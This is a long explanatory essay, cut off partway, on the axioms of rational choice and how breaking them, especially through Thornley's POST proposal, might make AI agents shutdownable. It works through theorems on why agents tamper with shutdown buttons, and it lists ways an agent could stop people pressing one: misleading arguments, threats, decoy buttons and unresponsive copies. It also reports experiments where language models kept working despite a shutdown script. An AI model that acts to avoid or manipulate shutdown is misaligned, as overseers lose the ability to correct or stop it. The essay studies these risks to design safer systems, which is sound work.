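# Training AI Systems to Break Axioms of Rational Choice as a Safety Measure

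## What are the axioms of rational choice, and what does it mean for an AI to break one?

Decision theory, a field shared by philosophy and economics, studies how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. The standard theory holds that a rational agent's choices meet a short list of conditions, called axioms. One of them implies, for example, that anyone who always picks tea over coffee and coffee over water should also pick tea over water. Economists use the axioms to model shoppers and investors, and philosophers debate whether a reasonable person has to obey them. Some AI safety researchers want to train AI systems to reliably break one of the axioms, because theorems suggest that an agent that meets all of them will often have reason to resist shutdown.

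The philosopher Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls the general approach constructive decision theory. It uses decision theory's simple formal conditions to design and train artificial agents. Thornley argues that such simple conditions are easier to instil. A goal such as "always do what people want" depends on the full complexity of human preferences, and a training process can miss it in many ways. The tea-and-coffee condition fits on one line, and a condition that requires an agent to violate an axiom can be just as short.

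### Preference as a pattern of choice

The word "preference" has two established senses. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take a preference to be a judgment that one option is more desirable than another, and this judgment then explains what the person chooses. The revealed preference tradition in economics identifies preference with the choosing itself. Thornley adopts a behavioural sense as shorthand, without claiming that it captures the ordinary meaning of the word, since anyone trying to build an agent that allows shutdown cares about what the agent will do:

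- An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would choose X every time in choices between the two.
- An agent lacks a preference between X and Y if and only if it would choose between them at random, sometimes taking X and sometimes Y.

The assumption that an agent with no preference between options chooses randomly is a convention. Some theorists suppose instead that the agent sticks with whatever it already has. Thornley objects that many sets of options include no obvious status quo.

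The notation X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, X ∼ Y means that it is indifferent between them, and X ≽ Y means that it either prefers X or is indifferent. Indifference is only one way of lacking a preference, and this distinction is important to the safety proposals.

### Rankings, gaps and cycles

The two most basic axioms concern the ranking of options:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
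- Transitivity: for any X, Y and Z, if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

A shopper has complete preferences over the bread in a bakery if they can rank any two loaves or call them a tie. Transitivity requires that if the shopper likes rye at least as much as wheat, and wheat at least as much as white, they also like rye at least as much as white. When there are finitely many options, preferences are complete and transitive if and only if there is a utility function u that gives each option a number, with u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y (X is liked at least as much as Y). The options then form a single ranking from best to worst, possibly with ties.

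Thornley illustrates a gap with a customer at an ice cream shop. On Monday the shop has pistachio and mint, and the customer picks between them at random. On Tuesday it has mint choc chip instead of mint, and the customer picks at random between that and pistachio. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and the customer reliably chooses mint choc chip over plain mint. These choices don't seem strange, but no utility function fits all three. If either pistachio or mint had a higher utility, the customer would reliably choose it on Monday, so u(pistachio) = u(mint). By the same reasoning, Tuesday's choice implies u(pistachio) = u(mint choc chip). Therefore u(mint) = u(mint choc chip), but Wednesday's choice requires u(mint choc chip) > u(mint). Thornley concludes that the problem is with using numbers to represent the customer's preferences, because trios like this one are an ordinary part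 of life.

If the customer had been indifferent between pistachio and mint, the chocolate chips would have decided the choice. Thornley, posting on the Alignment Forum as EJT, illustrates indifference with two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. An indifferent agent always takes the fuller pot once a bill is added to or removed from one of them. By contrast, someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album will probably still be unable to choose if the egg comes with an extra dollar. An agent with no preference between two options is indifferent if every improvement or worsening of either one would create a preference, and has a preferential gap if some would not. The gap may be limited in size, since Thornley's customer would take pistachio if the shop put raisins in the mint, but a gap of any size violates completeness.

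A random pick between two options is compatible with both indifference and a gap, so it takes the trio of choices to tell them apart. If one looked only at single pairs, completeness would seem to follow automatically from treating preference as a summary of choices, because an agent has to choose something. The Stanford entry makes this point about revealed preference theory. Gustafsson (2022), who defends completeness, agrees in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the distinction needs some such basis in behaviour. He observes that relabelling all of an ordinary agent's indifferences as gaps would change nothing practical, so he stipulates that gaps are insensitive to at least some worsenings. If an AI system chooses randomly between two options, that is therefore not yet evidence of a gap. The tester also has to improve one of the options and see whether the system still chooses randomly.

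Cyclic preferences violate transitivity, and the classic argument against them is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. In Gustafsson's example, an academic in 1955 holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an assistant professorship at $6,000, and contract C, an associate professorship at $5,500. The academic prefers B to A because it pays a lot more, C to B because it carries more prestige for only slightly less money, and A to C for the same reason. The academic therefore pays the dean $20 to swap A for B, another $20 to swap B for C, and another $20 to swap C for A. The academic ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

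Gustafsson grants that an academic who knows the full sequence in advance can avoid this loss by reasoning backwards from the last trade. The academic would accept the third swap, so accepting the second means ending up with A and less money, which is worse than staying with B. The academic therefore swaps once, to B, and stops. But Gustafsson has another version that works on people with foresight. The dean first asks for $20 to leave the academic alone with contract A. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer a free swap from A to C, and if the academic refuses that too, a free swap from A to B. At the last step, the academic would choose B over A. The middle step is therefore a choice between C and B, and the academic would choose C. The first step is then a choice between A minus $20 and C. Having A rather than C is worth more than $20 to the academic, who therefore pays the dean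 to keep a contract they already have.

This argument is better than the popular version, but it still assumes that only the options that remain should guide a choice, and that paying for what one could have kept for free is irrational. It also leaves open how often anyone meets such a dean. Gustafsson regards that frequency as irrelevant to rationality, but it may matter to an engineer. His separate money pump against preferential gaps requires more premises.

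### Choosing between gambles

An agent that acts in the world rarely chooses between certain outcomes. It chooses between lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Two more axioms apply to these:

- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
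- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

Independence means that whatever two gambles have in common should not affect the choice between them. Someone who would rather own a bicycle than a radio should also prefer a raffle ticket for the bicycle to one for the radio, if both raffles have the same odds and the same consolation prize, whatever it is. Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Many people feel that no chance of death, however small, could be worth $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that these same people would cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

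In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved what the four axioms amount to together. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the sum

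EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

where pₖ is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome oₖ. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale. The lotteries also give a way of measuring it. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, and raise the chance of Cardiff in a Cardiff-or-Amsterdam lottery until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

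The theorem shows that an agent that meets the four axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, whether or not it actually calculates expected utilities. The theorem doesn't restrict what the agent wants, so u might track paperclips or the user's bank balance. Because the result is an "if and only if", an agent that breaks any of the four axioms cannot be an expected utility maximiser in this sense. The theorem doesn't mention exploitation or lost money, though EJT warns that it is commonly misread as doing so. The claim that agents lose out by violating the axioms comes from money-pump arguments, whose assumptions one can reject.

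Human beings supply the best-known violation of independence. The French economist Maurice Allais described it in 1953, and it takes the form of two choices between raffles with a hundred tickets each:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose L2 over L1, because L2 is a sure thing, and L3 over L4, because they might win nothing either way and L3 has the bigger prize. But L1 and L2 pay the same as each other on tickets 35 to 100, and so do L3 and L4. On the remaining tickets, the choice between L1 and L2 is identical to the choice between L3 and L4. In terms of expected utility, preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), while preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse inequality, so no utility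 function u is consistent with both preferences.

### Choosing from longer menus

So far every choice has been between two options. When there are three or more, an agent can also go wrong by letting its ranking of two options depend on which other options are available. X ≻ₘ Y means that the agent ranks X above Y when choosing from menu M.

- Menu-independence: for any two menus M and N that both contain X and Y, X ≻ₘ Y if and only if X ≻ₙ Y.

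A diner who chooses salad over soup, but switches to soup when the kitchen adds a steak to the menu, breaks the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Economists often work with a related condition that refers only to what the agent picks. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) states it as the Chernoff axiom. Let C(S) be the set of options the agent is willing to choose from menu S. If S is part of a larger menu T, then C(T) ∩ S ⊆ C(S), which means that any option the agent would choose from the larger menu, it would also choose from the smaller one if available. The diner breaks this axiom too, because they would choose soup from the menu of three but not from the menu of two.

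Apparent menu-dependence sometimes goes away when the options are described better. Gustafsson considers a person who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences seem cyclic, but staying home makes this person a coward only when the alternative was mountaineering. If "home" and "home as a coward" count as different outcomes, the cycle disappears. But if outcomes could be split without limit, no pattern of choice could break an axiom, so Gustafsson allows a split only where it is rational to care about the difference. Anyone who plans to build an AI system that breaks an axiom faces a version of the same problem, and has to decide what counts as a distinct outcome before calling any choice a violation.

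Regularity is the counterpart of menu-independence for agents that choose at random. If P(a | A) is the probability of choosing a from menu A, then:

- Regularity: P(a | A ∪ {b}) ≤ P(a | A) for any option b not already in A.

Under one axiom of rational choice, adding a new option cannot make an existing option more likely to be chosen. *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026), a paper on retail inventory, reports that researchers commonly view this as the weakest form of rational choice, and most standard models of consumer choice satisfy it. People sometimes violate it. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) describes an experiment in which one group chose between some money and a nice pen, while another group could also choose a less attractive pen. The extra pen made people more likely to choose the nice one. Marketers call this the decoy effect.

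Switching at random between several sensible rankings cannot make an agent break regularity. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) models the pen case as one person with four "selves", each with a fixed way of choosing. For the probability of choosing the nice pen to rise from 1/2 to 3/5 when the plain pen is added, one of the selves must have a weight of −1/10, which no ordinary lottery allows because probabilities can't be negative.

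### Violations by design and violations by accident

Language models already break these axioms without being designed to. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested several families of models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering complied more often than models that answered at once, and steering a model towards an emotion modestly lowered its score. Lapses like these look like failures of deliberation. The violations that safety researchers have in mind should instead persist when the agent thinks harder, and should occur only in the choices the designer picked out. An agent built on the ice cream pattern picks at random between pistachio and either kind of mint, but it must reliably choose mint choc chip over plain mint, or it is merely noisy.

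Telling the two apart takes care, because randomness alone proves little. Ok and Tserenjigmid list possible sources of random choice that include imperfect attention, mistakes and a taste for randomising. They also show that an agent choosing uniformly at random from every menu counts as maximally rational by their measure, because it acts just like someone indifferent between all the options. This is why "trembles", small chances of picking the wrong option, make an agent less rational on their index only up to a certain threshold. Beyond it, more trembling makes the agent more rational, because its behaviour is approaching uniform choice and it no longer makes sense to call the trembles mistakes.

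Read strictly, the behavioural definition implies that an agent choosing X over Y in 99 cases out of 100 has no preference between them, which is not a useful way to classify a real system. Ok and Tserenjigmid use a cut-off, λ. An option counts as a genuine choice from a menu if its probability is at least λ times that of the most popular option there. The less popular option's ratio is about 0.01 with a 99–1 split and about 0.96 with a 51–49 split, so any cut-off between those two numbers treats the 99–1 agent as having a preference and the 51–49 agent as lacking one. They check every λ because how much error to expect depends on the setting. An experimenter who reports that a trained system "lacks a preference" has also chosen a cut-off, and the finding depends on that choice.

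### What "irrational" means here

In this context, an irrational agent is one whose choices break an axiom. It need not be stupid, erratic or bad at getting what it wants, and philosophers dispute whether some violations are irrational at all. Completeness has the weakest claim to be a requirement of rationality. According to the Stanford entry, many theorists reject it as a requirement because they think rationality governs the judgments an agent makes but does not oblige it to have a judgment about everything. Ok and Tserenjigmid count von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves among the many experts who see nothing irrational in incomplete preferences. A popular compromise, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, allows an agent to have gaps in its preferences as long as it could fill them without breaking the other axioms. The ice cream customer passes this test, because ranking pistachio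 first, mint choc chip second and mint third would complete the customer's preferences without breaking the other axioms.

Some philosophers also doubt the other axioms. Some reject transitivity for options that differ in many respects. Among three cars, for example, speed might decide between one pair, safety between another and beauty between the third. John Broome answers that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. On independence, Buchak argues in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that people who give weight to risk in their decisions can be rational even though expected utility theory cannot capture their preferences. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs maintain that only expected utility maximisers are rational. Gustafsson defends all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump.

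Nobody has to settle whether rationality requires these axioms before training an agent. As EJT notes, philosophers use money pumps to argue that rationality requires an axiom, whereas people in AI safety have used them to predict that advanced systems will satisfy it. A capable machine could break an axiom that rationality requires, or satisfy one that rationality doesn't require. Thornley therefore sets aside the question of irrationality and asks only whether an agent can choose in the way the safety measure requires and keep doing so.

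## Why would breaking an axiom make an AI safer?

Some AI systems are easy to switch off. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, doesn't know that people could turn it off and can't stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts MuZero with an agent that has a goal, knows about its off-switch, and can interfere with it. Whether that agent shuts down also depends on its goal. Many goals would give it a reason to stay on, because it can't pursue them once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

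The shutdown problem is to design a powerful agent that (1) shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and (3) otherwise pursues goals competently. Without the third requirement the problem would be trivial, since a program that does nothing never interferes with the button. But Thornley points out that if the only safe agents are useless, developers may build useful agents that aren't safe.

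The problem goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report the damage, and preserves the programmers' control as it modifies itself or builds new systems. The paper's test case was shutdown, a crude form of correction simple enough to put into equations.

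### Why not reward the agent for shutting down?

In the model Soares and colleagues use, the agent acts once, the programmers then press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent gets the utility from its ordinary work. If they do, the agent gets a fixed reward c for shutting down and less for doing anything else, so it always obeys, but choosing c is difficult.

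Suppose that the agent expects a utility of 10 from its work if the programmers don't press the button and c if they do, and that it sees a 50% chance of a press. By giving up 1 unit of utility from its work to mislead them, it can cut that chance to 10%. Honest work then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c, and misleading the programmers has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c. The agent does better by misleading them whenever c is below 7.75. If it could instead give up 1 unit to alarm them and raise the chance of a press to 90%, it would do that whenever c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that for any action that sacrifices utility to make a press less likely, some reward is low enough to make the action worthwhile, and for any that does so to make a press more likely, some reward is high enough. The range between the two thresholds is safe in this example,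 but it shrinks as manipulation requires a smaller sacrifice. It also moves whenever the agent's prospects change, so an agent that was content to be shut down may resist after winning the lottery.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent always expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. Such an agent won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press or to keep its shutdown behaviour intact. For example, if it writes software for heavy construction machinery, it won't accept any inconvenience to make the machines halt on command. It also has a strange incentive to manage the news by causing the button to be pressed when events turn out badly. If a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, watching the toss has an expected utility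 of 5. But the agent chooses as if the button will certainly stay unpressed, so it can raise its expected utility to 10 by building a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails.

Later work fixed part of this. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that one naive version, which sets the compensating reward only once the agent has reached the point where the button can be pressed, may give the agent a reason to avoid that point. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) describes causal indifference, which scores a plan by adding how well it does if humans intervene to set the instruction to "continue" and how well it does if they intervene to set it to "shut down". Because the plan has to do well in both cases, the agent does not build helpers that ignore shutdown commands. This guarantee still assumes that humans remain vigilant under the agent's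 plan.

Soares and colleagues concluded that a solution might require abandoning utility maximisation, though they didn't know what could replace it. Abandoning it would mean breaking at least one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms.

### The First Theorem: from preference to tampering

The 2015 results apply only to expected utility maximisers. Thornley proves three theorems about a wider class of agents and lists their conditions separately, so readers can ask what happens when each condition fails.

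The first theorem concerns an agent with three available actions. It can Leave the shutdown button alone, in which case it thinks humans will press the button with probability g. It can try to Prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to f, or try to Cause the pressing, which raises it to h, so f < g < h. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once. P is the lottery over trajectories that the agent expects in that case, and U is the lottery it expects if the button stays unpressed. The three actions change only the probabilities of P and U.

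The theorem has six conditions:

- Menu-independence, which Thornley calls Option Set Independence.
- Transitivity.
- Backward induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action amounts to.
- Indifference to button manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Leave, Prevent or Cause.
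- Weak independence: if the agent is indifferent between X and Y, then shifting probability from X to Y within a larger lottery leaves it indifferent.
- Better Chances: for any probabilities p > q, the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers pX + (1 − p)Y to qX + (1 − q)Y.

An agent that meets all six will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers U to P, and Cause if it prefers P to U.

The proof first uses backward induction to turn each action into a lottery. If f, g and h are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, then Prevent is 0.1P + 0.9U, Leave is 0.5P + 0.5U, and Cause is 0.9P + 0.1U. But a trajectory includes the agent's past actions, so the U that follows Prevent is not quite the same lottery as the U that follows Leave. The theorem therefore assumes indifference to button manipulation and weak independence, which together make the agent indifferent between the three versions of U, and likewise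 between the three versions of P. Transitivity then ensures that if the agent prefers one version of U to its matching P, it prefers every version of U to its matching P. Menu-independence ensures that the ranking of two lotteries doesn't change when the third action is also available. The agent is then choosing between different mixtures of U and P. By Better Chances, if it prefers U to P, it prefers the mixture with the highest probability of U, which is Prevent.

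Better Chances is an "if and only if" condition, so an agent with no preference between U and P also has no preference between the three actions. In this idealised setting tampering takes no time or energy, and such an agent might still tamper at random. In reality tampering takes both, and an agent with no preference about the outcome may have no reason to use them. A designer could therefore hope to build an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button.

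### The Second Theorem: useful agents care about the button

The Second Theorem shows why an agent that meets the standard axioms can seldom be so unconcerned. Suppose an agent with menu-independent, transitive and complete preferences lacks a preference between X and Y. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so the agent must be indifferent between the two. By transitivity, anything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other, and anything it ranks below one it also ranks below the other. The two pots of dollar bills follow this pattern, since one extra bill always decides the choice.

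Thornley applies this to an agent trained to discover facts. To be useful, it must generally prefer finding more facts to finding fewer, at least when comparing lives of the same length. Suppose that it can find between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and that within each length it always prefers more. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Each short life can tie with at most one long life, because the agent ranks all the long ones strictly. The agent can therefore lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs and must have one in at least 30. In those cases, by the First Theorem, it has a reason to tamper with the button, either to cause it to be pressed or to prevent that.

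Thornley admits that the example is too tidy, since a useful agent only needs to generally prefer more facts. The count also doesn't show how often a deployed agent would face each pair. But the problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because the more finely an agent distinguishes between lives of equal length, the more preferences it must have between lives of different lengths.

### The Third Theorem: patience and its price

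An agent that disables a button loses time it could have spent discovering facts, so one might hope that it wouldn't find tampering worthwhile. The Third Theorem relates this lost time to the agent's patience, its willingness to give up something now for more later.

Suppose that the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether it shuts down straight after today's work or after one further idle day. Compare three lives:

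- A: no facts today, 101 tomorrow, then shutdown.
- B: 50 facts today, none tomorrow, then shutdown.
- C: 50 facts today, then shutdown.

The agent prefers A to B and is indifferent between B and C, so by transitivity it prefers A to C. It would give up 50 facts today to avoid being shut down tomorrow, which suggests it would use all the resources it could have used to find those facts to prevent shutdown instead. A more patient agent would give up more facts.

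The general version doesn't assume that the agent wants to live longer. Let L be a life in which the button stays unpressed, and let S be the same life cut short by shutdown. A patient agent will prefer L to some alternative, L−, that brings more utility early and less later. It will also prefer some other alternative, L+, to L if L+ brings less utility early but enough extra later. Completeness leaves three possibilities. If the agent prefers L to S, then it prefers L+ to S, so it would sacrifice early utility to avoid shutdown. If it prefers S to L, then it prefers S to L−, so it would sacrifice early utility to be shut down. If it is indifferent between L and S, both results follow. Besides completeness, the proof uses transitivity, menu-independence and an assumption that the agent cares only about its utility at each step and the time of shutdown.

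Patience makes agents useful, but it also makes them willing to give up more to control the button. An agent with no patience would pursue only what it could get in the next moment, and Thornley expects that it would seem to be flailing wildly. However, the theorem concerns how much an agent would be willing to give up, not how much tampering would actually require. If developers could ensure that tampering always required more than the agent would give up, even a patient agent would leave the button alone.

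### Choosing a condition to break

If agents that meet all the conditions of these theorems will often tamper with the button, then anyone who wants to be sure that a useful agent never will must be sure that it breaks at least one condition. The whole approach rests on this reasoning. Thornley adds that we can be no more confident that an agent won't tamper than that it breaks a condition. But breaking a condition isn't enough, because the violation has to be in the right place. An agent could violate completeness by having gaps in its preferences between brands of coffee and still fight to stay switched on.

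Constructive decision theory turns this into a procedure in which we ask, for each condition, whether it is feasible to train a useful agent to break it and whether doing so would help keep the agent from tampering. The table below roughly summarizes Thornley's first pass through the list. It includes patience because the Third Theorem depends on it.

| Condition | Theorems that use it | Could a useful agent break it? | Would that protect the button? |
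|---|---|---|---|
| Menu-independence | 1, 2, 3 | Possibly; Armstrong's indifferent agents do | Partly; those agents still tamper in some cases |
| Transitivity | 1, 2, 3 | Perhaps | Hard to see how |
| Completeness | 2, 3 | Still under study in 2024 | Possibly, if the gaps fall between long and short lives |
| Weak independence | 1 | Perhaps | Hard to see how |
| Backward induction | 1 | Hard to see how; it wouldn't think even one step ahead | Moot |
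| Better Chances | 1 | Hard to see how; it couldn't act sensibly under uncertainty | Moot |
| Indifference to button manipulation | 1 | Yes, through a trained aversion to tampering | Only if the aversion is general and strong enough |
| Patience | 3 | Yes, but it becomes less useful | Only while tampering costs more than the agent would pay |

No row has a clear yes in both of the last two columns.

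The most obvious approach is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button. A developer could put the agent in situations where it can block someone's access to the button and reward it for not doing so. After enough practice, it would reliably let people reach the button. But the agent could keep people from pressing it in many other ways. It could hide behaviour that would alarm them, talk them out of it with misleading arguments, make threats, recruit other agents, set up a decoy button, or create copies of itself that don't respond to the real one. Training against each of these might produce a general aversion to tampering, or only a list of specific aversions that misses other methods. Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell which of these the training has produced, or whether the aversion is strong enough to hold when the agent sees an unusually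 good opportunity to tamper.

Soares and colleagues had already objected to a similar idea, adding penalties for deception and manipulation to an agent's utility function. They argued that the agent would still have a reason to influence its programmers, so it would search for methods that didn't fit the definition of the penalised behaviour. They compared adding the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil, when it would be better to build a toaster that doesn't overheat.

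Breaking completeness comes closer to that ideal, because the incentive to tamper may never arise. In the Second Theorem, completeness turns a lack of preference into indifference. Without it, the fact-finder could rank the six short lives among themselves and the six long lives among themselves, and still lack a preference in all 36 mixed pairs. In the Third Theorem, dropping completeness adds a fourth possibility, a preferential gap between L and S, which leads to neither of the bad results. Thornley mentioned this option in 2024 only as work in progress. It became POST, the proposal that an agent should have preferences only between lives of the same length.

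### Keeping the axioms and changing the goal

Other researchers have tried to solve the problem without breaking any axiom, for example by giving the agent the goal of being shut down. In Thornley's model, such an agent prefers P to U and always chooses Cause, which violates the second requirement of the shutdown problem. Supporters accept this and try to arrange the agent's surroundings so that it does no harm.

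Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, imagine a developer worried that an AI might learn to hack. The developer makes shutdown the AI's only final goal, locks the shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code, and offers access to the safe in exchange for completed tasks. If the AI can't hack, it has to complete the tasks to reach the button. If it learns to hack, it can open the safe and shut itself down. They see three benefits. Shutdown is easier to define and reward than human flourishing. An AI that has shut down can't keep gathering resources to make sure it has met its goal, as a paperclip-making AI might after its thousandth paperclip. The goal also works as a tripwire, because an AI that acquires the dangerous ability uses it to shut itself down.

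Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the tripwire with two nested sandboxes (sealed computing environments). The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to escape it, and a simple shutdown button sits just outside the inner sandbox. If the worry is unrestricted internet access, for instance, the designers could set up a public website where a single visit triggers the shutdown. Useful work is only the AI's secondary goal, which it pursues when it can't reach the button.

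The most direct objection, already raised in the 2015 paper, is that an AI that wants to be shut down but can't reach the button may manipulate people into pressing it by behaving badly. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure is fairly safe, since developers can shut the system down and try again with better incentives. They suggest a slow shutdown for misbehaving systems, which would first cut the AI's computing power to a level too low for further manipulation. Their reply is plausible for an AI that produces disturbing pictures to get attention, but much less reassuring for one whose first attempt to alarm people does serious damage. They also concede that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so it would not be fully corrigible.

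Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using the scheme would never create a dangerous AI, but it rests on four assumptions. Every dangerous level of capability must lie above a level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger. That AI must immediately escape and press the button. The developers must then stop building stronger systems. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, remarks that no engineer can guarantee the last assumption. The second is also doubtful, since it excludes sudden jumps in capability. Conitzer presents the idea as a backup to use alongside other methods.

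Another way to keep the axioms is to make the agent uncertain about what humans want. In the off-switch game, a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, such an agent has a reason to let people switch it off because their decision to do so is evidence that carrying on would be bad. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that if the agent can get the same evidence elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and decide for itself. An agent with incomplete preferences would not need to be uncertain about its goal.

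Soares and colleagues also warn that the programmers may make a mistake in how they tell the agent to learn. They imagine a system that is meant to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans but is unsure what produces it. The system would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist being switched off even as people objected to being drugged, because it is uncertain about how to satisfy people, not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

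### What changes when someone asks

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the theorems leave out the most important event, the request to shut down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he argues that the First Theorem describes only what an agent prefers when nobody has made that request. He gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it if left alone but to drop it when told to, so its preference given the command is the opposite of its unconditional one.

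Thorstad therefore adds a step to the model, in which a human may request shutdown before the agent decides what to do about the button. The request could change the agent's beliefs, since an urgent request is good evidence that carrying on will lead to disaster. An agent that wants to avoid disaster may then prefer to be shut down, even though it meets all six conditions. The request also becomes part of the trajectory. An agent that respects human wishes could be indifferent between tampering and not tampering when nobody has requested shutdown, but not when tampering would mean defying a request. Such an agent breaks indifference to button manipulation without any special training against tampering.

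An advocate of the theorems can reply that the problem often begins before the request. The agent in the 2015 model always shuts down once someone presses the button, so its conditional preference is exactly right. But it still has an incentive to mislead the programmers, because it would rather they never pressed the button. Thorstad's statement of the shutdown problem requires that agents not try to prevent requests, but in the enriched model the human moves first, so the agent has no chance to prevent one. If the agent could act earlier, its unconditional preferences would matter again. Thorstad could answer that an agent that cares about people's wishes would want to hear their requests, but that answer depends on whether the agent has that concern.

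The argument about beliefs has the same weakness. A request gives an agent a reason to stop only if the agent cares about whatever worries the humans. An agent that values nothing but paperclips has no reason to stop when it learns that people find its plans catastrophic, because the plans will still produce just as many paperclips. Thorstad anticipates this objection and says that advocates would then have to state and defend the assumption that advanced agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people express those preferences emphatically. Thornley argues only that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad's dog often disobeys but won't eat its owner, and an agent that sometimes disobeys is likewise far from one that would carry on into an existential catastrophe after an explicit warning.

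This is a strong point against using the theorems as evidence of existential risk, which is Thorstad's main target. It is a weaker objection to the engineering project. A developer may want to shut a system down because it is wasting money or corrupting a database, and then the request is not a warning of catastrophe. The argument about enriched trajectories also leaves the basic inference intact, because it protects the button by having the agent break one of the conditions. The remaining disagreement is about how far ordinary training can be trusted to make respect for shutdown requests general and strong enough. Thorstad is more optimistic about this than Thornley, and also thinks that Thornley's alternative reduces performance too much.

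Experiments offer some support for each side. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave language models a list of maths problems and announced partway through that a script was about to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt also told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, as Thorstad's argument would predict, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested. But Perez notes that most models in Schlatter's study became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown came from the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, instead of from the user. All these models are more than a year old, and none of the tasks involved serious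 harm.

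## How would an agent with gaps in its preferences allow shutdown?

Thornley's POST proposal breaks completeness, and it is the only plan of this kind that anyone has worked out in full. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, a sequence of states and actions that ends when the agent shuts down, and its length is the number of time steps before then. The condition has two parts:

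- The agent has a preference between many pairs of same-length trajectories.
- The agent lacks a preference between every pair of different-length trajectories.

Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips, and write ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ for a life in which it makes 5 paperclips at the first step, makes 4 at the second, and then shuts down. If the agent satisfies POST, it prefers this life to ⟨5, 3, shutdown⟩, which has the same length. It has no preference between either of them and ⟨1, shutdown⟩, even if the longer life contained a million paperclips. Raisins were enough to give the ice cream customer a preference, but making a life better or worse never gives this agent a preference between lives of different lengths.

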